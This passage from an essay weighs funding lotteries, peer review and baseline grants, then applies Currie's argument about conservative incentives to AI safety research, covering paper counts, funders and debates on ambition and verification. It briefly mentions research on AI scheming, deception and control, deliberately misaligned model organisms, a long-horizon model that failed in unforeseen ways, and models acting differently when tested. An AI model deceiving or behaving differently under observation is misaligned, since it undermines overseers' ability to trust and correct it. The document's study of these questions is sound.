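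The result also depends on how far from familiar work reviewers can judge projects. On a grid of 150 × 150 squares, the lottery beats peer review if that distance is two or three squares, and triage still beats peer review at four or five. Avin thinks two squares is realistic because of an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, in which reviewers gave their best scores to proposals where about half the key terms were new, and much lower scores to those where more than 70 per cent were.

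If Avin is right, a lottery could be well-adapted to a broad field but not to a narrow one. Existential risk research looks like a broad field with short-sighted reviewers, but nobody has measured either property. Avin's model also assumes that all scientists are equally able, so it leaves out any benefit of peer review in weeding out poor ones. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealized model.

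Avin's case for lotteries also draws on evidence from real grant applications. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, Avin (2018) discusses a study of 2,705 applications to Australia's main medical research funder. The study resampled the reviewers' scores to see how much each decision depended on chance. It found that 9 per cent of the proposals would always have won a grant, 61 per cent never would, and 29 per cent sometimes would. Avin suggests that a funder could accept the clear winners, reject the clear losers and draw lots for the rest. The choice among the rest is already partly random, and a lottery would make that randomness open.

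### Lotteries or a little money for everyone

Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that Avin left out an older way of protecting unusual research, giving every scientist a modest sum without competition. Avin's model also replaces scientists who fail to win a grant with newcomers whose ideas may have nothing to do with existing work, though real newcomers have often trained in an existing laboratory and continue its research.

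In Sakamoto's simulation, 20 scientists compete for part of the budget. The rest is either split equally among all 20, as baseline funding, or given to five chosen by lottery. Scientists who do no research for two consecutive rounds have to leave. Baseline funding does clearly better when fewer than about a fifth of newcomers come from other disciplines. Above that level, the two methods perform much the same, with the lottery slightly ahead.

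Baseline funding helps because it gives scientists more time to cross a valley and find a new hill. If a scientist in an unpromising area wins nothing in the competition, and *α* is her chance of doing no research in a given round, she can expect to last (1 + *α*)/*α*² rounds. With Sakamoto's standard settings and 60 per cent of the money awarded by competition, *α* is about 0.75 under the lottery and 0.37 under baseline funding, so she can expect to last about 3 rounds under the lottery and 10 under baseline funding.

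Most people who study existential risk trained in another field, so existential risk research may be one of the fields where Sakamoto finds little difference between the methods. Sakamoto acknowledges that baseline grants may be too small to pay for any research. In *New arguments for a pure lottery in research funding*, Roumbanis (2024) proposes combining the two approaches, with a lottery without peer review and a large increase in block funding.

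### What happened when funders tried it

Avin reviewed the early lottery schemes in *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018), which appeared in the same special issue as Currie's paper. The Health Research Council of New Zealand started its Explorer Grants in 2013, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery to its Experiment! programme in 2017. The European Research Council and many others have since adopted partial lotteries, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026). Most of them draw lots among all proposals that pass a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this can fund a weaker proposal over a clearly better one.

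The Explorer Grants made a randomized trial possible, because chance decided which of the shortlisted applicants got the money. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). These intervals are too wide to rule out a useful benefit or a modest loss. The trial measured the effect of winning a grant, so it doesn't show whether a lottery picks better projects than a panel.

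Experiment! comes closer to that comparison. It made 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications. A jury that did not know the applicants' names picked some winners, and the foundation drew others by lot from the proposals the jury considered fundable. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a summary by a group that works to reform research assessment, reports that both sets of projects had very similar results, including publications and patents. The lottery also brought in more early-career researchers, women and projects from small subject areas. It apparently did not harm quality, but similar results are not evidence that it produced more original science.

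The most relevant evidence for Currie comes from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which gives small grants for research that may well fail. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that applicants' past citations mattered less under the lottery, while signs of novelty in their earlier work mattered more. Winners then combined fields in more unusual ways than unsuccessful applicants did. About a fifth of the winners said that their original approach had failed. Vingre adds in *Funding high-risk research* that citations varied more between these projects than between the fund's conventional ones, as expected of riskier work.

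These findings fit Currie's hopes, but the programme also hides applicants' names, keeps grants short and tells everyone that failure is acceptable, so the lottery may explain only part of them. It is also unclear whether lotteries make scientists bolder when they apply. The Volkswagen Foundation says that its lottery encouraged riskier proposals, but Vingre and colleagues found that the Austrian procedure did not fundamentally change how applicants behaved.

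The savings from lotteries are also uncertain. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that drawing lots first and reviewing afterwards cost 68 per cent less than conventional review. Yet Sakamoto cites a survey that found applicants in New Zealand spent as long on their proposals as they had before the lottery. The British Academy said in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) that applications for its small grants had risen by about 70 per cent since it introduced a lottery in 2022. It extended the trial to 2028, partly because it did not yet know how the research would turn out.

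### What Currie recommends

Currie does not recommend lotteries or any other particular reform, and says that deciding which changes would help the study of existential risk is "above my paygrade". The experiments he mentions are trials of new funding methods, the US National Science Foundation's grants for potentially transformative research, and the journal *PLOS ONE*'s policy of publishing any methodologically sound result. He proposes that researchers use models to suggest reforms, compare the models with detailed descriptions of real fields, and then try out the promising reforms.

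Currie insists that such trials be fair, because they put scientists' livelihoods at risk. He thinks the research programme should include safety nets for those scientists, but he does not say what form these should take. Baseline funding would be one, since people whose projects failed would still have some money to continue, whereas a lottery on its own leaves the losers with nothing. The Austrian programme reduces the harm from failure by keeping its grants small and not using them to fund PhD students, so that nobody's doctorate depends on a project that its funder expects may fail.

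## What the argument implies for AI safety research

Currie names artificial intelligence among the technologies that could end humanity, but he does not study AI safety as a field. Applying his test to the field means asking what obstacles to knowledge it faces now and whether its incentives suit those obstacles.

### A field that can now run experiments

When Currie wrote in 2018, nobody had built the AI systems he worried about, so researchers could only reason about them. Researchers can now give a real model the same task many times, change one detail, and count how often its behavior changes.

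Some experiments imitate problems that researchers expect to face later. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes trials in which one language model judges the work of a far more capable one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Cold search probably suits a question like this. Researchers can measure how well the weaker model judges, change one part of the method and measure again, so it makes sense to start with the changes most likely to help.

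Experiments have not removed second-order uncertainty, though, even for models that already exist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways while staff were using it. The company's existing tests had not captured these failures, so it paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. It found the failures by watching the model at work, as Rovelli would expect, rather than by jumping to an unlikely hypothesis.

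Currie's four features still apply to systems that nobody has built yet. Experiments on today's models help only as far as later models resemble them, and a weak model may be a poor stand-in for a human supervisor. AI safety researchers therefore face two epistemic situations, one when they study existing models and another when they study future systems, and incentives that suit one may not suit the other.

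### What safety researchers publish

The best recent count of safety papers is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examines how the field treats racial harm. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. They found 2,182 safety papers, including 34 from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025.

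Three subfields account for 72 per cent of these papers: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses (422); and alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended (398). Only 28 papers deal mainly with scheming and deception, control of untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

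The classification seems reasonably reliable. A second language model agreed with the first on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research in 98 per cent of cases, and on which group of subfields it belonged to in 85 per cent. After correcting for chance, the two models agreed less well on whether safety was one of a paper's main aims.

The definition of safety matters more. Silva and Oduro count work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Only 27 per cent of its safety papers that also appear in Silva and Oduro's sample count as safety under their narrower definition. Silva and Oduro also leave out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Many tests for dangerous capabilities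 probably appear in those places, so the figure of 28 papers is likely too low.

Two of the count's most striking results mean less than they seem to. Conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97.1 per cent of the safety papers, but that is close to their share of all the papers in the sample, about 97.5 per cent. The share of papers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. The subfield barely changed in size, with about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, and its share fell because the rest of the field grew.

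Even a perfect count of topics could not show that the field searches cold, because Currie measures distance from what researchers already believe. People who all work on interpretability may be trying very different ideas, including some that are unlikely to work. The mix of topics has also changed quickly. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking, testing or constraining models rose from 18 per cent to 60 per cent. This shift could reflect exploration, or researchers moving together from one popular topic to the next.

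The evidence about methods supports Currie's worry better, since he says his account can also cover the range of evidence a community gathers. Almost 94 per cent of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, while about 1 per cent study people and 0.8 per cent draw on deployed systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of expert opinion, attributes this imbalance to grants and fellowships that favour technical work, and to assumptions that elite universities and large laboratories share about what counts as good research. The paper argues for more research on people, so it is not neutral, but the count also found little research of that kind. Whether this narrowness does any harm depends on the research question. A survey of users is unlikely to reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, but it could show when people trust a model too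 much.

### Who employs and funds them

Delaney and colleagues looked at 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about better ways of training models on human feedback and 24 per cent were about interpretability. One paper was about "model organisms", which are deliberately misaligned models built for study, and none were about risks from several AI systems interacting or about controlling models that might be misaligned.

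Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each approach might benefit a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its products more useful. Companies gain from training on human feedback because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. The researchers identified three neglected areas in which companies' incentives were unlikely to grow much stronger: model organisms, interacting systems and designs that are safe from the outset.

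These figures are now out of date, but companies still employ many of the people who could do such research. In March 2026, Olson roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the whole field at about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

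Outside the companies, AI safety research depends heavily on one funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $550 million of giving in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. For 2026 it expects about $1.8 billion, a little over half of it from Coefficient Giving. Many of these numbers are guesses, and some of the money may be counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation, the largest of the funders that gave nothing in 2025, may give $250 million in 2026. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose systems the field studies.

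Currie lists centralized funding as a source of caution, and Coefficient Giving makes big grants. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of AI grantmaking reports a $160 million grant for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. But the funder has cut back the committee decisions that Stanford blames for caution. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An initial $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

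Fast decisions by a few people make it easier to fund unusual research, but they also make the field's direction depend on what those people find plausible. Their influence starts before anyone applies. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker reports spending most of their time trying to get better proposals, partly by suggesting research agendas and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. This could make the field more creative, or it could lead many applicants to propose similar work.

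Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's culture in a 2024 ethnography, observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues describe close-knit networks that share a jargon and rely heavily on trust and reputation, and they warn of an epistemic monoculture. In the A-to-E example, such a community would resemble the three researchers who all favour A. The ethnography shows how shared beliefs could form, but it does not measure how many approaches the community has missed because of them.

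### Ambitious research and creative research

Members of the field disagree about its incentives too. Dan Braun, an AI safety researcher, started one argument with a post on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field. He wished the median safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems, and thought jobs and funding were both biased against this. He wanted to thank people whose ambitious projects had not worked out, including projects that others had thought hopeless from the start.

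One critic agreed about jobs, because AI companies push their staff towards whatever problems currently seem important, but disagreed about funding. The critic also thought that LessWrong's readers were too credulous about new, ambitious directions, and that interpretability had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. Braun accepted that all the ambitious directions he had in mind had some funding, but guessed that one independent researcher he admired could earn at least ten times as much by joining a company and doing less ambitious work.

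A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then counted about $40 million of grants in the past year for more ambitious work. The count included only mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety, done by people who knew the LessWrong literature well. The grantmaker offered the figure as a limit on how strong the funding bias could be, not as proof that there was none. For comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety work in 2025. Because the recipients already shared much of the community's background, the figure is weak evidence of how outsiders with strange ideas would fare.

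Several people in the discussion said that ambitious proposals are hard to judge. They often have no short-term milestones, and one commenter thought that only a few dozen people could assess them seriously, most of whom had strong opinions and favourite directions. A lottery would avoid relying on those opinions. But the commenters also believed that good judgement about which problems to pursue was very scarce, and a lottery would not select for it.

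Braun used "ambitious" mainly to describe how much a project could achieve, whereas Currie uses "creative" to describe how much it differs from what people already expect to work. If a hundred people pursued a popular plan to understand neural networks completely, their work would be ambitious but wouldn't make the community more creative. A small, odd experiment may be creative without being ambitious. Braun's examples include some interpretability, which belongs to the largest subfield in Silva and Oduro's count, and agent foundations, which is one of the smaller ones.

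One commenter thought ambition could get in the way of creativity, because people who want a big result drop interesting ideas they don't yet know how to scale up. Others pointed out that newcomers learn more from narrow projects with quick feedback. Braun agreed that such projects are valuable but wanted people to notice when they were choosing them and why.

### Searching widely and accepting strictly

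Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, seems at first to want the opposite of what Currie wants. He argues that AI safety research needs "very conservative inference" because a false claim of safety could be catastrophic. Researchers who study AI's abilities can show that a model does something, but safety researchers have to show that a model won't do something, even in rare cases or when somebody is trying to make it misbehave. Navaie therefore wants independent teams to try to break important safety claims before anyone relies on them.

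Navaie supports his case with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite at least one of these could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie scored all ten papers himself, and a larger study with two scorers is under way.

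Another weakness of the pilot is that a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results, because nobody has had time to do one. A fairer check would look for later papers that tested the same claims. The pilot also does not compare safety research with ordinary AI research, so it cannot show that safety research is any worse. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero. Yet his table gives partial credit to three of the four research areas, which under his scoring rules means strong internal checks but no independent ones.

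Currie advises researchers on which ideas to try, and Navaie on which results to believe. A community can try many unlikely ideas and still demand very strong evidence before it trusts any of them. Currie's definition allows this, since he says that a field's standards, as well as its incentives, should fit its problems. Navaie also asks much less of exploratory work. Researchers with an early idea would only have to label their conjectures, keep a list of their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. His full set of rules applies to claims that people use to justify releasing a system or making policy.

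Strict reporting could even help a wide search. Navaie wants researchers to publish their failures, which would give the field a shared record like the one that helped in the A-to-E example.

The two aims still compete for time and money. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. On a budget of $1 billion, that would be $50 million to $100 million a year, more than the $40 million of ambitious work that the grantmaker counted. Navaie would also require an analysis plan and a replication package for any empirical claim that researchers use to steer a research agenda. An unusual idea has to reach that point before it can attract followers, so the extra work may fall hardest on people who have few colleagues and little money. Navaie worries that his rules could deter exploration, and he wants to study whether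 they do.

### Which pressures apply where

Currie draws his ten sources of conservatism from an account of academic science, but much AI safety research happens outside academia. Nobody has measured how strongly each source affects the field, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Source of caution | Company laboratories | Grant-funded groups | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Weak; they can publish on their own websites | Weak, for the same reason | Strong |
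| Informal gatekeeping | Strong; managers influence what people work on | Strong; reputation counts for a lot | Strong |
| The public eye | Strong; customers and regulators are watching | Moderate | Weak |
| Centralized funding | Strong; the employer pays | Strong; one funder dominates | Moderate |
| Explicit success criteria | Strong if the work has to help a product | Moderate; some funders accept vague goals | Strong for ordinary grants |
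| A single standard for publication | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Disciplinary focus | Strong; most of the work is technical | Strong, with some recent exceptions | Strong |
| A crowded job market | Weak for established researchers | Strong for newcomers | Strong |
| Shared teaching | Moderate | Strong where people come through the same fellowships | Strong |
| Passing on success | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

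Some of these pressures could be useful. A company that rewards work on its current models will get a lot of careful research on systems people are using, and cold search may be the right approach there. The same incentive is poorly suited to research on systems that do not exist yet, because a product team gains little from an idea that may matter in five years or not at all.

The differences between the columns also matter, because companies, grant-funded groups and universities may settle on different approaches if they are cautious in different ways, as the cold searchers who favour A, B and C do. AI control is an encouraging case. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, but Coefficient Giving credits Redwood Research, an independent laboratory, with pioneering the subject and has recently recommended more than $70 million to expand the laboratory's work. Delaney and colleagues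 give a similar reason for suggesting that outside funders should make different bets from the companies.

The benefit shrinks if all three kinds of organization recruit from the same fellowships, read the same forums and depend on the same few funders. Coefficient Giving is bringing in mathematicians, who have different training, but this will widen the search only if they are free to choose problems that the existing community would not have chosen.
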